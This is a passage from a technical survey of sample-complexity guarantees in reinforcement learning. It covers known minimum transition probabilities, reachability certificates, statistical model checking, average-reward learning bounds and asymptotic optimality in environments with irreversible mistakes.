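The experiments compared two versions of the algorithm, both of which have the asymptotic guarantee. One updates the estimates after every step, while the other waits until the run ends and applies the same updates in reverse order. In the FireWire model, the goal is at least 76 steps away. The reverse version had exactly the right value for the start state after 215 samples. The step-by-step version still had an error of 1.0, the largest possible, after 280 million samples. With step-by-step updates, the goal's value moves back by one state per run, and averaging with all the earlier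 zeros reduces it along the way.

The reverse version is fast on the six benchmarks with value 1 partly because of luck. Its first update completely overwrites the old estimate, so a single successful run sets every estimate along its path to 1, which is the correct value on those benchmarks. Where the goal is reachable only half the time, one lucky run would also set the estimates to 1, which would be too high. In the CSMA model, whose optimum is 0.5, the reverse version needed about 10 million samples to get within 0.01 of the optimum.

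Quasar provides no bounds on the value. Chang and Bansal measured its error against values computed from the full models and ended each run once that error had stayed below 0.001 for a while. In a real learning problem nobody has those values, so an engineer would need another stopping rule.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967, long before these algorithms, E. Mark Gold studied learners that can end up right without detecting that they are. Gold's learner receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time and proposes a grammar after each. It identifies the language in the limit if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then stays with a correct one. It doesn't have to announce that it is right. Gold also considered two stricter requirements. Finite identification requires the learner to announce its success at some point, and fixed-time identification requires it to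 succeed by a step chosen in advance.

A PAC guarantee resembles fixed-time identification with a small allowance for error. A learner that knows it is in either the corridor or its twin achieves finite identification, because the first exit reveals which door is right. The staged algorithm, Le and colleagues' algorithm and Quasar find an optimal policy only in the limit.

Suppose the language has finitely many sentences and the learner always guesses that it consists of exactly those heard so far. After the last new sentence, the guess is correct and never changes again, but the learner can't rule out hearing another new sentence. Similarly, a reinforcement learner whose policy has stayed the same for 50 stages can't rule out a transition it has never seen.

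Gold proved that no learner who hears only correct sentences can identify, even in the limit, every finite language and at least one infinite language. A teacher can present a finite part of the infinite language until the learner guesses that part, then add more sentences and wait again, so that the guesses never settle. A finite MDP with fixed probabilities prevents this kind of delay, because a learner that keeps returning to the start and trying every action will, with probability 1, see every reachable transition infinitely often.

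Some tasks also demand less than identification. *Language Generation in the Limit* requires the learner only to produce new valid sentences, not to identify the language, and proves that this weaker requirement makes far more possible. An agent that needs only a good policy has a similar advantage over one that must identify its whole environment. In the Pacman benchmark, the staged algorithm came within about 0.01 of the optimum after seeing fewer than half of the possible transitions. To announce that it had succeeded, it would have needed a lower bound on the probability of any unseen transition, which a known p_min provides.

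## Certifying a policy when the rarest transition has a known probability

A known p_min also helps an engineer check a policy after training. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study whether samples can be used to prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. They show that no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every environment, but that a sufficient size can be computed if p_min is known.

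### A score that falls on average

The proof they look for is a certificate called a ranking supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. A ranking supermartingale gives each state s a score V(s) of at least 0 such that, in every state outside the target,

V(s) ≥ E[V(s′)] + c.

Here s′ is the next state under the policy and c is a fixed positive number. The score may rise on a particular step, but on average it falls by at least c per step until the agent reaches the target.

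Suppose a policy always pushes the right door in the corridor, and the door opens with probability 0.01. A score of 100 for g and 0 for h works, because the expected score after a push is 0.99 × 100 = 99.

Each step outside the target lowers the score by at least c on average, and the score can't fall below zero. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most V(s)/c, which is 100 in the example. If the agent had a positive probability of never arriving, that expectation would be infinite, so it must arrive with probability 1. The bound is also useful because it limits the expected delay, which a guarantee of arrival with probability 1 does not.

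In a finite environment, a ranking supermartingale exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, including states it never visits. The corridor fails this condition because an agent in the wrong room q stays there forever, so no score for q can fall. The example above works only if the engineer first removes q, which is valid only if the policy can never reach q.

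### No budget from samples alone

Akshay and colleagues prove their impossibility result using an environment with three states. The agent goes from the start to a waiting state, then moves to the target with probability x at each step. Until the learner observes that move, its data look the same as in an environment where x is zero and no certificate exists. As with the first exit from the corridor, the number of samples needed to observe the move grows without limit as x tends to zero.

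The argument assumes that the learner must also be right when no certificate exists. If it knew that one existed, it could output the scores 2, 1 and 0 without any data and be right for every positive x. A different pair of environments removes the need for this assumption. In the first, state a can move only to b, and b only to the target, each with probability x per step. In the second, a and b are swapped. A valid score must be higher for a in the first environment and for b in the second. Until it sees a move, the learner can only guess which environment it is in, as in the lower bound for the corridor and its twin.

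Checking a proposed certificate is just as hard. A certificate that assigns 1 to the waiting state and 0 to the target is valid if x is positive and invalid if x is zero. To be right with 95% probability in both cases, a checker needs at least 2,943 samples if x is 0.001, and about ten times as many if x is 0.0001.

### Ruling out an unseen exit

A known p_min limits how long a possible transition is likely to stay unseen. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this to decide when an agent is in a region it can't leave. They require

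n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p_min)

samples of each action that seems to stay in the region. For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 299 samples. In the corridor, 299 pushes of a₁ that never lead to q would let an engineer remove q with 95% confidence.

A larger environment needs more samples per state-action pair, because the chances of error add up. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 pairs, and each can have at most 1/p_min = 100 successors. Ashok and colleagues divide δ equally among these 4,000 possible transitions, so each gets 0.0000125. This raises the number of samples needed per pair from 299 to 1,124.

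### From the learned model to the true environment

A certificate requires more than ruling out unseen exits, because the average fall in the score also depends on the transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues estimate these from samples and use the expected number of steps to the target as the score. It satisfies V(s) = 1 + E[V(s′)], so in the estimated model it falls by exactly 1 per step on average. A computer can find this score by solving a system of linear equations.

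The expected score may fall by less in the true environment. Let η be the sum of the absolute errors in all the estimated probabilities, and B the largest score. These errors change the expected next score by at most Bη, so the true fall is at least 1 − Bη. If η is below 1/B, this bound is positive and the certificate also holds in the true environment.

This condition does not involve p_min. An engineer can read B off the computed certificate and get a confidence bound on η from the sample counts. Akshay and colleagues need p_min only to say in advance how accurate the model must be. Let D be the distance to the target, meaning the number of transitions on the shortest path from the farthest state. From any state, the policy follows such a path with probability at least p_min^D, so the expected time to the target is at most D/p_min^D. To allow for estimation errors they replace p_min with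 p_min/2, and they then require a model whose total error is at most

(p_min/2)^D / (2D).

Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² samples. For p_min = 0.01, this means roughly 10⁵ samples for D = 1, 10¹⁰ for D = 2 and 10²⁵ for D = 5. D is also unknown, and the only safe substitute is the number of states minus one.

### Seven benchmarks

Akshay and colleagues tested how demanding the transfer condition is. For each of seven environments, they computed the certificate from one set of transition probabilities, then they altered the probabilities slightly to get the "true" environment. They calculated the smallest fall in any state exactly, without sampling.

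| Environment | Largest score B | Total error η | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest true fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph without cycles | 3.13 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Gridworld | 5.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 15.7 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.933 |
| Cycle with one bottleneck of 0.01 | 82.5 | 0.02 | −0.65 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 200 | 0.0167 | −2.33 | 0.500 |
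| 100 states | 10,667 | 0.01 | −105.67 | 0.958 |

The condition fails in three of the seven environments, but the certificate is valid in all of them. Where the condition holds, it also bounds the expected time to the target. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.1, this bound is 20/0.6, or about 33 steps.

A single rare transition is enough to make the bound loose. It lengthens the wait in every state that depends on it, and B is the largest wait. The condition multiplies B by the total error, as if all the errors were in one state and moved probability from the target, which has score 0, to the state with the highest score. But most transitions lead to states with similar scores, so moving a little probability between them barely changes the expected score. In the 100-state environment, the bound allows the score to rise by more than 100 per step, whereas in the five states that Akshay and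 colleagues list, the score falls by between 1.000 and 1.022.

Part of the looseness is easy to remove. A state's probabilities must add up to 1, so the errors in each state sum to zero and only half of η can be misplaced probability. The fall is therefore at least 1 − Bη/2, which is 0.175 for the cycle with one bottleneck. That is enough to certify this cycle, but the other two environments still fail.

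The success in all seven also depends on where the errors happened to fall. In the cycle whose forward probabilities are all 0.01, the scores are 150, 200 and 150, the same as in a ring where each state moves to either neighbour with that probability. If the whole error of 0.0167 had affected one transition into the target, cutting its probability from 0.01 to about 0.0017, the score in the state before the target would have risen by 0.25 per step on average. The policy would still have reached the target with probability 1, but this certificate would no longer have proved it.

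### Is the exponential sample size necessary?

Akshay and colleagues leave this question open. The answer seems to depend on how the learner can sample.

When an agent can only take steps and reset, a large number of steps is sometimes unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) describes a chain in which each move forward succeeds with probability p and each failure sends the agent back to the start. With p = 0.01 and three moves, the agent needs 1,010,100 steps on average to reach the target once. Each additional move multiplies this number by about 100.

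A learner that can query any state directly can do much better. In a finite environment, a policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state exactly when every state has some path to the target, so observing one path from each state is enough to certify the policy. With 100 states and p_min = 0.01, 757 samples per state reveal such paths with probability at least 95%.

These paths also give a certificate. With r = p_min/2, a state that is d transitions from the target gets the score r + r² + … + r^d. The agent moves one transition closer with probability at least p_min, and the average drop in score from these moves outweighs the average rise from any setbacks. But the score falls so slowly that its bound on the expected time is useless. The expected-time certificate takes more work to obtain but is more informative.

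If the paths appear in the data, they are conclusive even if p_min is unknown, because one observation proves that a transition is possible. The engineer needs p_min to fix the number of samples in advance, and to infer that a transition is impossible when it never appears in the data. An environment with traps requires this inference, because the engineer has to show that the policy never enters a trap.

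### Statistical model checking

Many policies can't reach their target with probability 1, so an engineer needs to estimate how likely they are to succeed. Statistical model checking simulates a system and computes a confidence interval for the probability that it meets a requirement. Ashok and colleagues do this for reachability with a known p_min, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues guess p_min in stages. The interval covers the highest probability any policy can achieve. To check a finished policy, the engineer can run the same method with that policy's action as the only choice in each state.

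The engineer can stop the algorithm at any time, and the current interval contains the true value with probability at least 1−δ, but it may still be too wide to be useful. Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 models. With only p_min known, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six models, but on five it still covered everything from 0 to 1. This was a large improvement on an algorithm from 2014, which would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update on a model with 272 states.

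Another version of the learner knows how many different next states each action can lead to. Once it has seen them all, it knows that no others exist. It produced intervals narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 models and found the exact value on eight. Knowing the number of possible outcomes can therefore help much more than knowing a lower bound on their probabilities.

A 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time when the sample size is fixed in advance, but an engineer who keeps checking until the interval looks narrow enough has many chances to stop at a wrong one. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most earlier methods ignored this problem, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Ashok and colleagues avoided the error by giving each round of checks a smaller share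 of δ, which made the intervals wider.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with probability at least 1−δ, contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously. Their program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. It still requires a list of the possible transitions, or a p_min from which to infer them, and better statistics can't remove that requirement.

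### Other quantities that provide a guarantee

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use a time, the ε-recurrence time T, instead of a probability in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and keeps revisiting all the states there. Under a given policy, T is the number of steps within which a run has visited every state of such a region twice, with probability at least 1−ε. By then, one can tell from the run what it will do forever. For the whole environment, T is the largest such time over all policies that always play the same action in a given state.

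If T is known, their algorithm has a PAC guarantee for every LTL formula, with a sample size polynomial in T. They tested it on a gridworld with 12 states, including those of the automaton, and 4 actions. For T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, and the program took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the optimum, but every run they observed found an optimal policy.

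Perez and colleagues also prove an upper bound on T for engineers who know only p_min. In the gridworld, p_min is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true T is 19. The sample size grows with the cube of T, so knowing p_min is a very poor substitute for knowing T here.

Svoboda and colleagues use the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps a policy takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as zero. The user sets a limit ℓ on this distance, and the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best policy that respects the limit. For 5 states, 2 actions, ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.1, their bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the distance.

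Choosing ℓ assumes nothing about the environment. If ℓ is too small, the guarantee remains true but covers fewer policies. In the earlier waiting-state example, the agent can take a 90% chance of success at once, or wait about 10,000 steps on average for certain success. With ℓ = 100, the best permitted policy succeeds about 90% of the time, because it can hardly ever wait. The guarantee holds, but the user doesn't get the best chance of ever reaching the goal. Setting p_min too high is worse, because the guarantee may be false.

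*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) makes similar assumptions for games in which two players take turns acting in the same environment. It extends the expected conditional distance to these games. Each player can run its own algorithm without sharing data, but both must know the distance in advance and cooperate during learning. Without cooperation, one player could end every game immediately and prevent the other from learning anything.

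*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which players move simultaneously. Its algorithm must be given the set of possible transitions, and its sample bound assumes that exploration can reach every relevant combination of a state and the players' actions with probability at least p_reach. The bound is proportional to 1/p_reach, so a hard-to-reach state increases it much as a rare transition does.

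| Known in advance | What the engineer must supply | If the value is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| p_min | a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability | the guarantee may be false |
| Number of successors | how many next states each action can lead to | the guarantee may be false |
| ε-recurrence time | an upper bound on the time until long-run behaviour shows | the guarantee may be false |
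| Expected conditional distance (one agent) | a limit on the average length of successful runs | the guarantee covers only faster policies |
| Possible transitions and p_reach | the full list, and a lower bound on the chance of reaching each case | a missing transition may make the guarantee false; too high a p_reach makes the promised sample size too small |

### Where p_min could come from

Ashok and colleagues consider knowing p_min a fairly light assumption. They note that bounds on the rates of chemical reactions are typically known, and that anyone can read p_min from the code of a model written in the language of the model checker PRISM. The same should be true of many simulators, because a designer wrote down every random draw. The engineer still has to consider combinations of draws. If a simulator draws a sensor fault with probability 0.01 and, independently, a motor fault with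 probability 0.001, both occur in the same step with probability 0.00001. A p_min obtained this way applies to the real system only if the simulator includes everything that can happen there.

A hardware failure rating is of limited help in setting p_min, because it gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and p_min must be a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The more reliable the part, the smaller p_min must be. Suppose a manufacturer rates a part at no more than one failure in ten million hours, and the robot makes ten decisions a second. If the part fails exactly at the rated limit, the probability of failure per step is about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the robot would have to run for about 3,400 years to have a 95% chance of observing a failure.

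The choice of states also affects p_min. If an engineer replaces one state, "sensor fault", with 100 states for different kinds of fault, some transition probabilities become at least 100 times smaller. Merging the states again raises p_min, but the model then can't distinguish a harmless fault from a dangerous one.

Svoboda and colleagues object that such parameters contradict the premise of reinforcement learning that the environment is unknown. This objection is weak for a simulator whose code the engineer can read, but strong for a robot in a public place, where nobody can list everything that might happen. For such a robot p_min is a guess, and it can't be reliably estimated from a log because the rarest transitions may not appear there. Without p_min, 299 trials with no exit show with 95% confidence only that the probability of an exit is below 0.01 per trial. If it were just under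 0.01, an exit within the next 1,000 trials would be almost certain.

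## Average reward over an endless run: learnable only if the environment mixes fast enough

An engineer who can't justify a value for p_min may still know how quickly the agent recovers from a setback. If the objective is average reward, a bound on that recovery time restores the PAC guarantee.

The average reward of a policy, also called its gain, is

ρ = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T → ∞,

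where each reward lies between 0 and 1. Every step has the same weight, so a permanent breakdown at step 1,000 reduces the average to 0, whereas discounting at γ = 0.99 would hardly register it. A temporary loss has no effect, so an agent that wastes its first million steps can still have the best possible average.

### One rare transition

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0 per step while off and 1 per step while running. Each attempt to start it succeeds with probability x, and once started, it runs forever. If x is 0, the average reward is 0, and if x is one in a billion, it is 1. At γ = 0.99, the same change in x raises the discounted value from 0 to only about 0.00001, out of a possible 100.

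The agent has nothing to decide with this machine, so the learner can fail only at estimating the average. The choice of policy matters if the running machine has two speeds, one of which breaks it permanently with probability x per step. Always using the safe speed gives an average of 1, and always using the other gives 0. Until the first breakdown, the learner can't tell from the data which speed is safe, so no sample size is enough for every x, as in the corridor.

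### Span, diameter and mixing time

Now suppose the machine has one speed and breaks with probability 0.001 per step, but the agent can repair it. While it is broken, the agent can either wait or attempt a repair, which succeeds with probability 0.1 per step. The best policy always repairs, and the machine then runs 99.0% of the time. Researchers use three quantities to describe how fast such an environment recovers:

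- The bias of a state is the total reward the agent collects from there beyond the long-run average. The span H is the difference between the highest and lowest bias under the optimal policy. Here it is 1/(0.001 + 0.1) = 9.9, so starting with a broken machine costs the agent 9.9 units of reward in total.
- The diameter D is the expected length of the slowest journey between two states, if the agent takes the fastest policy for each journey. Here it is 1,000 steps, because the agent has to wait for the machine to break. An off switch that takes the machine straight to the broken state would reduce D to 10 without changing the best policy.
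- The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on where the agent is. More exactly, the probabilities of being in each state must differ from their long-run values by at most 1/2 in total. This takes 13 steps under the best policy and 1,386 under the policy that never repairs.

Theorems that use the mixing time usually require it to be bounded for every policy, but it is infinite for a policy that makes the agent alternate between two states forever. The span H depends only on the optimal policy and is never larger than the diameter D or eight times the slowest mixing time, so a sample bound in terms of H is generally the most useful.

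*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* explains why slow mixing requires more data. Successive observations are correlated, so an agent must wait about one mixing time for each nearly independent observation. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 independent observations, or about 130,000 steps if the mixing time is 13.

### Environments with and without a way back

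An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can get the agent from one to the other, as in the repairable machine. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, such as a start-up phase. In both classes, the best average reward is the same from every starting state. In a general MDP, it can depend on the starting state. The two-speed machine belongs only to this general class, because its best average is 1 if it starts out running and 0 if it starts out broken.

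For weakly communicating MDPs, Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, prove that a learner with a generative model needs on the order of

SAH/ε²

samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound. Zurek and Chen gave an explicit version in 2026, with 802²·H·ln(8SA/δ)/ε² samples per state-action pair. For the repairable machine with two actions in each state, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 4.1 × 10¹¹. The constant in their lower bound is billions of times smaller, so the true requirement may be far lower.

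The span H alone can't measure how hard a general MDP is to learn. In the two-speed machine, the optimal policy earns exactly the long-run average from each state, so H is 0, yet the learner may need arbitrarily many samples. Zurek and Chen therefore add the transient time B. Every policy eventually confines the agent to states that it revisits forever, and B is the longest expected time before this happens, over all policies and starting states. In the two-speed machine, B is 1/x. They prove that on the order of SA(B+H)/ε² samples are enough for general MDPs, and they prove a matching lower bound.

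To see why B and 1/ε² multiply, suppose that each speed eventually locks the machine into either a good state or a bad one. One speed leads to the good state 50% of the time and the other 51%. Seeing one lock-in takes about B samples, and telling these odds apart takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 lock-ins. If B is 10,000, each speed needs about 100 million samples.

### Replacing the average with a discounted sum

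The proof solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1. For a fixed policy, the discounted value satisfies V(s) = r(s) + γ·E[V(s′)]. Over an endless run, V(s) and V(s′) have the same average, so the average reward equals 1−γ times the average of V over the states the agent visits. It therefore lies between

(1−γ) · min V and (1−γ) · max V.

For the repairable machine at γ = 0.999, these limits are 0.9804 and 0.9902, and the true average is 0.9901. The gap between the limits is roughly (1−γ)H, so the discounted solution is reliable only if γ is close enough to 1 to make (1−γ)H small compared with ε.

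Zurek and Chen set γ = 1 − ε/(12H). For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 12,000 steps, and the learner has to solve the discounted problem to within 10, where values can be as high as 12,000. The usual discounted rate grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so it would give a sample size proportional to H/ε³.

They remove the extra factor of 1/ε by showing that the total discounted reward varies much less than the worst case allows. Under the optimal policy, the values of any two states differ by at most about H. Each block of H steps therefore adds about H² to the variance, and only about 1/((1−γ)H) blocks matter after discounting. This makes the variance on the order of H/(1−γ), or 120,000 in this example, compared with a worst case of 1/(1−γ)², or 144 million.

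For general MDPs, H + B replaces H in the formula for γ. In one example, a risky action gives a reward of 1 per step but leads with probability 1/T to a state that gives no reward forever, while a safe action gives 0.5 per step forever. If T is 10,000 and γ is 0.99, the risky action has a discounted value of 99 and the safe one 50, although their long-run average rewards are 0 and 0.5. Even an agent that knows the environment perfectly will choose the risky action if it maximises discounted reward, until the effective horizon exceeds about 10,000 steps.

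An engineer with a fixed amount of data should choose γ to suit that amount. In Zurek and Chen's 2026 theorem, the effective horizon is √(nH/ln(8SA/δ)), where n is the number of samples per state-action pair. For the repairable machine, with H = 10 and a million samples per pair, the horizon is about 1,240 steps. With 100 times as much data, the horizon is ten times longer.

### Learning without knowing the span

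These choices of γ require an upper bound on H, which an engineer rarely has. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) proves that no function of S, A and H limits how many samples a learner needs to estimate H. In the paper's three-state example, the agent can settle in a state that gives a reward of 1/2 per step or in one that gives R on average. If R is just below 1/2, the first state is better and H is 1/2. If R is just above 1/2, the second state is better, but reaching it from one state takes 1/p steps on average. With p = 0.001, H jumps to about 500. Distinguishing R = 0.499 from R = 0.501 takes on the order of 250,000 samples, and the number grows without limit as R approaches 1/2.

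This doesn't make it impossible to find a good policy. Zurek and Chen prove a similar result using two environments with only one action, so every policy is optimal, but the span is still impossible to estimate.

If the environment is communicating, a learner can estimate the diameter instead. The algorithm of Tuynman and colleagues first finds a number between D and 4D, then uses it as an upper bound on H. It needs no numerical facts about the environment in advance, and it uses on the order of SAD/ε² + S²AD² samples. However, D can be much larger than H, as in the repairable machine without an off switch.

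The undiscounted plug-in method computes the best average-reward policy for the estimated MDP and doesn't need to estimate D. Zurek and Chen prove that its error is at most 54·√(D·ln(24S³A/δ)/n). But an engineer who doesn't know D can't compute this bound to decide when to stop sampling.

Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, solve the stopping problem without estimating H or D. Their algorithm computes lower and upper limits on average reward, (1−γ)·min V and (1−γ)·max V, from the estimated model and widens them to allow for sampling error. It tries a range of effective horizons, each twice the last, and doubles the data until one horizon gives limits within ε of each other. The policy it outputs then has an average reward of at least the lower limit, and no policy can exceed the upper limit. In a weakly communicating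 MDP, with probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm stops after on the order of SAH/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This guarantee falls between an asymptotic guarantee and a PAC guarantee. Nobody can compute the sample size in advance, but the learner can detect when it has finished, as in Gold's finite identification. An engineer can use it for deployment because the final policy comes with a tolerance and a failure probability, but training may last longer than the budget allows.

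The stopping rule also depends on the agent always being able to return to states it has left. In the two-speed machine, a broken machine has value 0 and a running one has the maximum value, so the limits are 0 and 1 for every γ. The stopping rule is therefore never met, however much data the learner collects.

### Learning from one uninterrupted run

A robot that can't reset itself has to reach each state by acting. Tuynman and colleagues show that a small span H doesn't guarantee fast learning in this setting. In their example, the agent occasionally slips into a state from which only one exact sequence of actions leads back. The lower bound on the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of states. With 11 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.01, it is on the order of 100 million steps, although H is at most 11. The diameter D is very large in this example, so a bound in terms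 of D remains possible, and they give an algorithm that needs on the order of SAD²/ε² steps for small ε.

Wang (2026) proves in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* that the extra factor of D is unnecessary in many cases. When ε² · min(S, D) ≤ 1, a single run needs on the order of SAD/ε² steps, the same as a generative model in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, this covers every communicating environment with up to 10,000 states.

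The algorithm saves time because it doesn't need equally many samples from every state. If the agent spends about 1% of its time in one of two states, collecting half the samples there would take about 50 steps per sample on average. Wang's learner first explores, favouring rarely tried actions, and then requests samples in proportion to how often it visited each state-action pair. Its own stopping rule uses the same kind of upper and lower limits, and the bound counts every step, including those in failed attempts.

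Low regret cannot replace such a rule, because deploying a randomly chosen past policy is reliable only with short episodes. For every N, Tuynman and colleagues construct an example in which a policy earns more than the optimal one for its first N steps but has a much lower average reward over an endless run.

Not knowing the span, H, also increases the reward lost during learning. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, give an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate of regret after about HS³A steps if H is known, and H²S³A if it isn't. For 10 states, 4 actions and H = 1,000, that is about 4 million and 4 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier practical algorithm that didn't need H had a bound of about 10⁸² steps. They also prove that, without knowledge of H, the reward lost in this early period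 must grow with H² in the worst case.

### Blackwell optimality

Wasting a million steps doesn't change a policy's average reward over an endless run. A Blackwell-optimal policy avoids such waste because it is optimal for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and that policy also has the best average reward, so it performs well in both the short and the long run. In the earlier example with T = 10,000, the safe action is optimal for every γ above about 0.9999.

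*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) shows that a learner can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in the limit but often can't tell that it has done so. In the paper's example, one policy earns 2 per step on average and the other earns 2 + θ. The first also collects a one-off reward of 3 when it starts in the second policy's preferred state. If θ is positive, only the second policy is Blackwell-optimal; otherwise, only the first is. When θ is 0, the learner can't confirm that the first policy is optimal, because no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive θ.

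The HOPE algorithm treats small differences as ties and uses the short-run rewards to break them. Its tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), so a difference of 0.01 may count as a tie until about step 100 million. In every communicating MDP, the probability that its current recommendation is wrong tends to zero.

A learner with this property can also stop in finite time, with a chosen failure probability, if and only if the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. In every state, one action must be strictly better than all the others when they are compared on both long-run average and bias. Two buttons with identical effects are enough to violate this condition, because the learner can never rule out a tiny difference between them. The same condition applies to finding a policy with exactly the best average. Accepting an average within ε of the best avoids the problem, because the learner doesn't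 have to resolve differences smaller than ε.

### Requiring that something keeps happening

Some safety requirements concern how often something happens. For example, "spend at least 5% of the time at the charger" is a constraint on a second average reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for such problems that grows in proportion to the transient time B.

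Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study an agent that maximises its probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another infinitely often with probability at least q. A delivery robot, for example, might have to keep serving its customers and, with probability at least 0.99, keep returning to its charger. Neither requirement limits the time between visits. A robot that returned to its charger after 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000 and so on would satisfy the charging requirement, so an engineer who wants to limit the gaps needs a different constraint.

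The best policy may use up all the risk the constraint allows. In one example, the agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving leads to the target or to a bad state with equal probability. If the agent must avoid the bad state with probability at least 0.9, the best policy stays on 80% of runs and leaves on 20%, so it enters the bad state on 10% of runs.

For this kind of problem, the learner needs on the order of 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair, where p is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities inside regions where the agent can circulate forever. The paper's counterexample shows that knowing B alone isn't enough. One action reaches a recurring target half the time, while the other succeeds with probability 1 if a particular transition has positive probability β, and never if β is 0. The agent settles into its long-run behaviour within two steps either way, but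 the learner still has to find out whether the transition exists, as in the earlier problem of checking a certificate. Average reward is less sensitive to rare visits, because a state visited once in 1,000 steps adds at most 0.001 to the average, whereas for recurrence those visits are enough for full success.

If the agent can't leave the bad states, learning to avoid them takes only B/ε² samples per pair, with no dependence on p. Knowing the transient time therefore restores the PAC guarantee for avoidance, as knowing p_min does. But for reliable hardware, an assumed transient time is just as hard to justify as an assumed p_min. For the robot part that fails once in ten million hours, B is at least 3.6 × 10¹¹ steps if the failure is permanent.

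When B and p are unknown, Wagner and colleagues prove only an asymptotic guarantee. After N samples per state-action pair, their algorithm uses N^(1/4) as a provisional upper bound on B. As N grows, both the constraint violation and the shortfall from the optimum tend to zero with probability 1. For the robot with the reliable part, the provisional bound becomes large enough only after more than 10⁴⁶ samples per pair.

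## Environments with irreversible mistakes: agents that are optimal in the limit and may ruin themselves on the way

A robot can't measure how quickly it recovers from breakdowns if its first one is permanent. The bounds on average reward avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can sample any state, or that the agent can always return to earlier states. An agent that gets a single run in the real world has no resets and may never see the same state twice. Asymptotic guarantees exist even for such agents, but an agent can ruin itself and still count as optimal under them.

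### Optimal from here on

In this setting, the agent picks an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The observation and reward may depend on the entire history, as they do for a chatbot, whose conversations never return to exactly the same state. The environment only has to be computable, which means that a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

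Let h be the agent's history so far. The value V^π(h) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, divided by the total discount weight so that it lies between 0 and 1. The best value that any policy could achieve from the same history is V⋆(h). Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

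V⋆(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history grows.

The earlier asymptotic guarantee compared values from a fixed start state. Here both values are measured from the agent's current position, so the definition doesn't count what the agent lost on the way. Other criteria have problems too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the general setting, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality therefore can't separate good policies from bad ones.

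The definition has three versions, which differ in the kind of convergence they require:

| Version | What must tend to 0 | Mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the gap itself, with probability 1 | only ones whose cost tends to 0 |
| In mean | the expected gap | large ones forever, if their probability tends to 0 |
| Weak | the gap averaged over time, with probability 1 | large ones forever, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |

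The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

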